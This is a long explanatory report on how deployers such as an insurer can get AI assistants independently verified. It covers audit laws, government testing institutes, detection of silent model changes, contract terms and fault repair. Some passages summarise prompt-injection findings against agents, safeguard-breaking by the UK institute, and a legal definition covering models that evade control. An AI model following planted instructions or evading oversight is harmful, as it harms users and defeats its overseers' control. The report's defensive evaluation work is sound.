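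The Connecticut law comes closest to what a deployer needs. Verifiers must have procedures to reassess a model after a material change, including a change in its training data, deployment context or intended use. A company that takes part can use its verification as evidence if a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only for harms within the approved scope. It can't use the verification against the attorney general, or if it misled the verifier. It is uncertain whether this is enough to attract companies. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the state's business association, CBIA, lists the pilot among its concerns about uncertainty for developers. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will have been running for only 15 months.

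**Illinois** has the only one of these laws that requires companies to be audited. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, from danger thresholds to the security of unreleased models. It must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these requirements. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other.

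Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to test any model. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls". The Act also doesn't say how low a risk has to be. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that had made precise promises.

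The auditor will see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The attorney general also receives only the redacted copy. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

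Hooper Lundy, a health-law firm, thinks the Illinois disclosures and audits may help healthcare organisations buy and monitor tools built on leading models. Developers must publish a report with each new model that lists the languages the model supports. The insurer could therefore check that Polish is among them, but developers don't have to disclose how well the model handles it.

**Virginia** has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to consider whether the risks are measurable, what standards already exist and what a licensing scheme would cost. The state budgeted $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so new experiments are unlikely.

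Congress hasn't passed anything comparable. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which includes audits twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the draft would also shield the verifiers from liability, though Kalkar and colleagues say the shield would not cover wilful misconduct. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would be fined $1 million for each violation.

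The same two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Kalkar and colleagues say it would require verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months. BillTrack50 adds that the department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a much stronger power than any in the state laws. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers to undergo audits, so it could end the Illinois scheme. California's would probably survive, because it imposes no duties on developers.

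### Whose questions the verifiers would answer

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these schemes focus on the companies that build leading models and on catastrophes. Illinois, for example, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control. AI systems that give wrong answers about insurance or unfairly reject job applicants do harm far more often, but that harm will rarely reach the threshold.

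The paper argues that lawmakers have confused whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. A developer might need evidence to decide whether to release a model, while a hospital might need evidence to decide whether to use the same model for discharge letters. If the new profession's verifiers train only on developers' questions, they may become very good at answering them but have little to offer the hospital. Kalkar and colleagues propose that verifiers also examine reliability, accessibility and effects on work, and that developers be required to share information with anyone verifying a product built on their models.

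There are good reasons to start compulsory audits with catastrophic risks, though. Courts can't compensate the victims of a pandemic, so it makes sense to check models before the harm occurs, and deployers can't do this themselves. There are also few enough leading developers for a state to audit them all. Auditing every business with a chatbot would cost far more and overwhelm the small number of qualified evaluators.

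Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has it. Checks that wait for deployers to ask questions would miss this. They also show that an audit of a leading developer can cover more than the Illinois one. Their list of risks includes addiction to AI and unreliable behaviour that harms users, such as false medical information.

These are convincing reasons to make audits compulsory for leading developers first, but not to license only evaluators who specialise in catastrophes. California's criteria cover any AI system or model in operation, and their breadth costs the state little because nobody has to hire a verifier. The more immediate danger is that buyers will misread the results. When the first Illinois audits appear, some vendors will probably advertise that their products run on an "independently audited" model, and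 the insurer will have to remember that the auditor checked whether the developer followed its own safety procedures.

### Testing by governments

Governments can also employ evaluators directly. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Both began as "safety" institutes and took their present names in 2025. Neither began with the power to demand access to a model or block its release, so they have relied on agreements with developers to test models that aren't public.

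These agreements can give evaluators more access than customers get. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models that didn't refuse harmful requests, and details of its safeguards. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws. An attacker who combined them could, in about half of attempts, have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Any business that used ChatGPT Agent benefited from this work without paying for it.

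Governments don't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download. In September 2025, CAISI ran several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers. It found that agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their material than agents built on leading American models. This matters to the insurer because its customers will upload documents. A vendor planning to use one of those models should have had to explain how it would prevent such attacks.

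But governments have interests of their own. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used CAISI's DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may be sound, but a buyer in another country would have more confidence in them if a second government had repeated the test.

Security concerns also limit what the institutes publish. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding a method that worked across a range of harmful requests took about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. This is encouraging evidence of progress, but the institute didn't name the two models, so a buyer couldn't use the result to choose between them.

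Both institutes spend most of their effort on national security, so they are unlikely to test how a product handles insurance questions. Their methods may be more useful to a deployer than their findings. The insurer has already used NIST's guidance to design its own test, and the British institute gives away Inspect, the software it wrote for testing models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft in Congress would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and have the commerce secretary choose its director. That would make CAISI harder to abolish but not independent of the government of the day.

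### An industry body like the stockbrokers'

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before release.

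Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

An AI version would have some advantages over a government office. The companies employ many of the people who know how to test these models and can pay salaries a government can't. They could also agree on tests quickly, while California has given its agency more than a year just to publish criteria for verifiers. If every developer ran the same tests under the same conditions, buyers could compare the results, which they usually can't do with the scores developers report today.

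Members might write tests they expect to pass, or tests too expensive for smaller competitors. Public members on the board and government approval of the rules would reduce this risk but not remove it. Even FINRA's inspections have failed badly. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board concluded that its examiners had missed opportunities to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford.

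Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has suggested that rivals test one another's models, including those of leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill and the incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them. Few companies would willingly show a competitor an unreleased model.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the people they affect, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. This seems right, and the comparison with FINRA is weakest here because a company expelled from a voluntary AI body for failing its tests could go on selling its model. Until a law requires membership, the proposed body would have more in common with a trade association that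 runs a laboratory than with FINRA.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a different model from finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. An AI equivalent, an "auditor of auditors", could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The insurer would probably find this more useful than a body that tests only the leading models, because it could look up whether anyone had found fault with the firm that produced its vendor's "independent" report.

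### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has had a compulsory AI audit since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to deployers, in this case employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

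The audit required by Local Law 144 is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share it selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its share divided by the highest share. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under other laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool chooses good employees.

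These audits at least produce behavioural evidence, which the Illinois ones may not, but the evidence doesn't always describe the employer's own candidates. A vendor can commission one audit that pools data from several customers, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely on it. The first figures that employer publishes may then cover only people who applied to other companies.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Soon after enforcement began, Lucas Wright and colleagues, mostly at Cornell University, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt because it doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues called this situation *null compliance*.

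Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's information line didn't reach the right place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Those violations are unproven, but the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline judgements.

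Part of the explanation is the law's definition of a hiring tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tool, and don't have to publish the decision. If recruiters look at a score alongside each CV, the employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters rarely interview anyone with a low score.

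Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results, because a low impact ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. Auditors told some of the same researchers that certain clients had paid for an audit and then kept the results private on legal advice. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts separately, so a full year could cost more than half a million dollars. That would worry many employers if they expected anyone to check, but enforcement depends on complaints from applicants, who may not know the tool exists.

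The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, because anyone could then see that a missing declaration was a violation. Connecticut's SB 5 requires transparency about hiring tools but no bias audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. That is cheaper for employers, but applicants won't learn whether a tool treats them fairly. Illinois is less likely to repeat New York's problem, because its audit requirement depends on revenue and computing power, which are harder for a company to dispute than the weight its recruiters give to a score. Only a few developers will owe a report in 2028, so a missing one should be easy to notice.

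## Keeping evidence current and getting faults corrected

An employer in New York City can rely on the same bias audit for up to a year, even though a vendor may change the software every few weeks. The insurer's own evidence can also go out of date, because its test of 3,000 questions covered one model, one system prompt, forty booklets and last year's mix of questions.

### How evidence goes stale

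| Change | Who makes it | How the insurer would find out |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The developer or the vendor | Release notes, if the vendor passes them on |
| An edited system prompt | The vendor | Probably wouldn't |
| A new tool or permission | The vendor, sometimes at the insurer's request | The settings page, if someone looks |
| A cheaper model under the same name | Whoever hosts the model | Testing, and perhaps not even then |
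| New policy booklets | The insurer | It made the change, though the claims department may not have told the project team |
| Different customers or questions | Nobody in particular | Its own call records |

Developers and vendors announce some of these changes. For example, a developer may give a date for retiring an old model, and the vendor then has to move its customers to a newer one. Other changes are unannounced, sometimes because the company doesn't know about them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes software bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Also in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts, which its maker blamed on rogue employees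 or a bad update.

Companies that host models may also change them to save money. They can *quantise* a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The quantised model may keep the same name, and its answers may be almost as good as the original's or noticeably worse.

The best evidence on how often silent changes happen comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 *endpoints*, each being one model as served by one company. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the average moved far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under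 one per endpoint per year.

No company has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four companies about the earlier cases. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Nearly all the suspected changes were to models that anyone can download, and the researchers found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. So if an insurer's vendor buys directly from a large developer, the vendor's own edits to the prompt are probably a bigger risk to the insurer than a secretly changed model.

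### Checking that it is still the same model

Asking a model what it is, the simplest check, doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to tell three models that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models mostly said they were. Even without this instruction, models gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

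A fixed set of questions is more useful. The insurer could ask the assistant the same 50 questions every Monday and compare the answers with the booklets. This would quickly reveal a serious fault, such as a folder that had failed to load. It would hardly detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, because the insurer would expect one wrong answer before the rise and two after it. A dishonest host could also recognise the questions and send only those to the genuine model.

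*Model equality testing* looks for a change in how a system answers, without marking any answers right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts several times to two systems, A and B. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which both answers have the same character. If *s*(A,A) is the average count for two answers from A, *s*(B,B) the average for two from B, and *s*(A,B) the average for one from each, the distance between the systems is

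*D* = *s*(A,A) + *s*(B,B) − 2*s*(A,B).

If A and B are the same model with the same settings, an answer from A should match one from B about as often as it matches another from A, so *D* should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a larger *D*, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new piles many times and see how often the shuffled piles give a *D* at least as large as the original.

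In simulations, the test typically caught about three-quarters of real changes (its median power was 77.4%) using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It did worse when the only change was a small reduction in precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 gave different answers from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which was among the nine and passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says Together saw no results before publication.

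The test can also compare a system's answers with its earlier ones, which suits the insurer better because it has no reference copy of the assistant. On the day of its main test, the insurer can ask 25 questions ten times each and save the 250 answers. It can repeat this every month with the same booklets in the folder. A large distance between the old and new answers would show that the model, the prompt or the retrieval software had changed, but not that the answers had got worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distances and differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

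Anyone who can set the temperature can use a cheaper method. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first token in reply to a given prompt, but a few prompts leave two tokens almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ, then watch for changes in the replies over time. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods, and it worked on most of the 131 endpoints they tried. The insurer's chat window has no temperature setting, but the vendor could run the check on its supplier's model and share the results.

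### What these checks miss

A test's ability to detect a change depends heavily on what has changed. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantised versions of smaller models. They also trained software to distinguish the text of original models from that of quantised ones, and it did no better than chance. In earlier work, the same set-up had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. These checks are therefore better at detecting a swap to another company's model than at detecting a slightly degraded copy of the right one.

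A host can also replace only some of the answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a host that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. They tried model equality testing and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks one answer from the host against many from a trusted copy. Honest hosts differ in temperature and other settings, so the researchers set the thresholds high enough that these differences wouldn't trigger an alarm. With those thresholds, neither test caught the substitution in 200 requests. The researchers used their own adaptations of both tests and short answers, so the tests might do better under other conditions.

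Their own method measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as those caused by a different temperature, and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the one-in-ten substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Across 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. But it almost never detected the substitution in long answers when the cheaper model was the previous release of the claimed one, served from the developer's own platform.

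This method won't help the insurer much. It needs a copy of the claimed model, and the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't release copies. It also raised a false alarm in 79% to 99% of audits where an honest host had added its own system prompt, and the vendor's assistant always has a system prompt.

An alarm can be ambiguous in other ways too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change in temperature only 8% of the time. It also flagged the same model 61% of the time when someone had changed how much it reasoned before answering. The paper treats that change as an honest adjustment, but a customer who pays for long reasoning and gets less of it may disagree.

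Deception is a much bigger risk with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. One Gemini model answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an endpoint that passes once may not pass later. The identity check isn't conclusive, and an ordinary software vendor is unlikely to use such a service, but the insurer should still ask which company hosts the model.

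*Trusted hardware*, which can certify what software it ran, may eventually provide stronger proof. It requires the host's cooperation, so for now buyers can ask for it in a contract.

### How large a re-test has to be

Suppose the vendor announces a new model, and the insurer wants to know whether the error rate has risen from 2%, the limit in the vendor's claim, to 4%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With *p*₁ for the old rate and *p*₂ for the new one, the number of answers it needs from each version is roughly

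*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 400 answers per version, as in the insurer's first test, the chance of detecting the rise would be about 38%. Smaller rises need many more answers. The assistant's real error rate seems to be nearer 1%, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 answers per version.

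The insurer already has 3,000 marked answers from the old version, so it needs only about 860 new ones to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. It can save more work by asking both versions the same questions, because some questions are hard for any version. If half of the old version's errors recur in the new one, about 780 questions are enough. The insurer should still replace some questions each time, in case the vendor's engineers tune the assistant to them.

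At 18 answers an hour, a claims handler would need about 63 hours to read 1,140 answers. If the automated grader works as well as before, it will flag between 50 and 75 of them, which a handler can read in about four hours, but handlers first have to recheck the grader on the new model's answers. In the usual mix, only about 114 of the 1,140 answers are in Polish. To detect a doubling among Polish speakers alone, the insurer needs a separate test with 1,140 answers in Polish.

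### When to re-test

A full re-test makes sense when the model changes, and the insurer should also rerun the hostile cases. For smaller changes, it can test what the change is likely to affect. If the booklets are new, it can ask about the clauses that differ, and if the assistant has a new tool, it can set tasks that use it. The effects of a prompt edit are harder to predict, because one sentence about being brief could make the assistant stop mentioning excesses. The insurer should run at least its fixed questions after every prompt edit, and the full test if the edit affects how the assistant answers or when it transfers a call.

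The insurer should also re-test when it starts serving a new group of customers, when complaints cluster around one subject, or when the monthly comparison triggers an alert. Even if none of this happens, a full test once a year is sensible, because unannounced changes are common and the checks for them are imperfect.

### What monitoring live use adds

Live conversations show what customers actually ask a machine, which last year's calls could only approximate. For an agent that changes accounts, the logs can also record every action, so the insurer can count every excess the agent waived last month instead of estimating the number from a sample.

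Errors in answers are harder to monitor, because someone has to read the answers. If handlers read 50 random conversations a week, with one answer in each, they will need about 23 weeks to collect 1,140 answers from a new version. If the error rate doubled, the insurer might not be reasonably sure of it for five months. Complaints may arrive sooner, but only about mistakes that customers notice. Even Anthropic, which could see its own traffic, took weeks to detect the bugs in 2025.

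Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the insurer tests for a change every week at the 5% level, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. It should treat a weekly alarm as a reason to run a proper test, not as proof of a fault.

Live errors can rise because the mix of questions has changed, even if the assistant hasn't. Suppose an assistant gets 12% of questions about cover and 0.5% of simple questions wrong. If a storm raises the share of questions about cover from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate will rise from 1.65% to 2.8% with the same software. The fixed questions help to separate the two explanations, because their mix stays the same. Customers are getting more wrong answers either way, so the insurer may want to send questions about cover to its staff until the storm claims are settled.

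### Terms to put in the contract

The insurer can do little of this without the vendor's cooperation, and the time to get that is before it signs.

| Term | What the insurer could ask for | Where the vendor may object |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The tested model, prompt and settings stay in place until an agreed date | The developer may retire the model sooner |
| Notice of change | 30 days' notice of anything that could alter the answers, with access to both versions in the meantime | Urgent security repairs can't wait, so the vendor reports those within a day |
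| Logs | Every conversation and action, with the model's name, the prompt version and the retrieved passages, in a form the insurer can export | The prompt is a trade secret, but a version number gives nothing away |
| Testing and publication | The insurer or its evaluator may test at any time, including with hostile cases, and publish the results | The vendor will want time to repair security holes first |
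| Incident notice | The vendor reports any fault that could affect the insurer within three days, even if another customer found it | It must protect the other customer's identity |
| Exit | The insurer may leave without penalty, with its logs, if the assistant fails an agreed test or the vendor misses a repair deadline | The two sides may argue about the test, so the contract should include the marking rules |

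Thirty days' notice gives one handler enough time to read 1,140 answers, even without the grader. The vendor can give that much notice only if the developer does, so the insurer should ask what the developer has promised. The insurer should also make sure the notice clause covers changes by the host, since hosts don't always explain their changes when outsiders ask.

The right to publish may be the hardest of these to get. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks leading developers to give embedded evaluators full editorial control, and a customer can reasonably ask for the same control over a report it has paid for. If the vendor refuses, the insurer should at least keep the right to show its results to regulators and other customers of the same product.

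A small insurer won't get everything on this list. Notice and logs should come first, because they let the insurer work out when to test and what went wrong. A fixed version is less useful if the vendor can withdraw it without notice.

### Whether reporting a fault gets it fixed

Outside testers can find faults that a company's own staff miss, but this helps customers only if someone then fixes the faults. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that potential testers outside a company far outnumber those inside it, bring different expertise, and can respond quickly to new problems.

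*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines whether there is public evidence that faults were repaired. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

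For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The study documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

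The 86% figure doesn't measure how many faults remain. A company may fix a fault without crediting the finder, or without announcing the fix at all, and the study wouldn't count either case. Companies may have legal reasons to keep quiet, since crediting the finder means admitting the fault existed. Whether a response is "proportionate" is also partly a matter of judgement. The other 25 findings got a public response, but some of those faults may remain too, because an announced safeguard can fail.

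Still, a silent repair is of limited use to a deployer. Suppose the insurer has told its staff to handle all questions about flood cover because the assistant gets them wrong. If the vendor fixes the fault without saying so, the staff will keep answering those questions for months. Unless the insurer tests the assistant again, it can't tell whether the vendor has fixed the fault silently or done nothing.

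Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. The insurer can get a modest version of these through its contract, which could require the vendor to acknowledge a serious fault within two working days and repair it within ten. The insurer has more influence over its vendor than an academic has over a leading developer, because it can stop paying.

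A good fault report makes it harder for the vendor to reply that it can't reproduce the problem. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant leaves out the £500 excess when customers ask about burst pipes. The insurer should send the date, the version, the full conversation and the page of the policy booklet with the right answer. It should also ask the question 20 times and report how often the assistant failed, because a vendor that tries it only once may see a correct answer. If the assistant failed 14 times out of 20, the chance of that is about 30%.

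When the vendor says it has corrected the fault, the insurer can ask about burst pipes in 60 new ways. If the assistant mentions the excess in all 60 answers, its failure rate on similar questions is probably below 5%. The insurer should also rerun its fixed set of questions, because an instruction to mention every excess could make the assistant invent one for a policy that has none.

### When the vendor doesn't act

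The insurer's first job is to protect its customers, and it can usually do that without the vendor. It can send all questions about burst pipes to its staff, or have the assistant show the relevant page of the booklet instead of summarising it. If the agent has been waiving excesses wrongly, the insurer can remove its permission to waive them. If the fault came with an update, the insurer can ask to go back to the previous version. For a high-risk system, EU law might also require the insurer to stop using it and tell the authorities.

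The company also has to correct the wrong answers already given. It should be able to identify from its logs the customers who asked about burst pipes while the fault was present. If 300 customers asked and the assistant failed 70% of the time, about 210 of them have the wrong idea about their excess. Writing to all 300 would be cheaper than arguing with them after they claim.

The insurer can then put more pressure on the vendor. If the fault is in the underlying model, the insurer can report it directly to the developer, though the developer may prefer to deal with the vendor, its own customer. Other insurers that use the assistant are probably affected by the same fault, and a joint complaint is harder to ignore. The insurer can also claim any refund the contract allows, tell its regulator, or publish the finding if it kept the right to do so.

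The insurer's last resort is to leave the vendor. It can do this quickly only if it has its logs, its test questions and enough trained people to answer the phone while it finds a replacement. If it closed its call centre when it started using the assistant, the vendor will know that the insurer can't leave soon.
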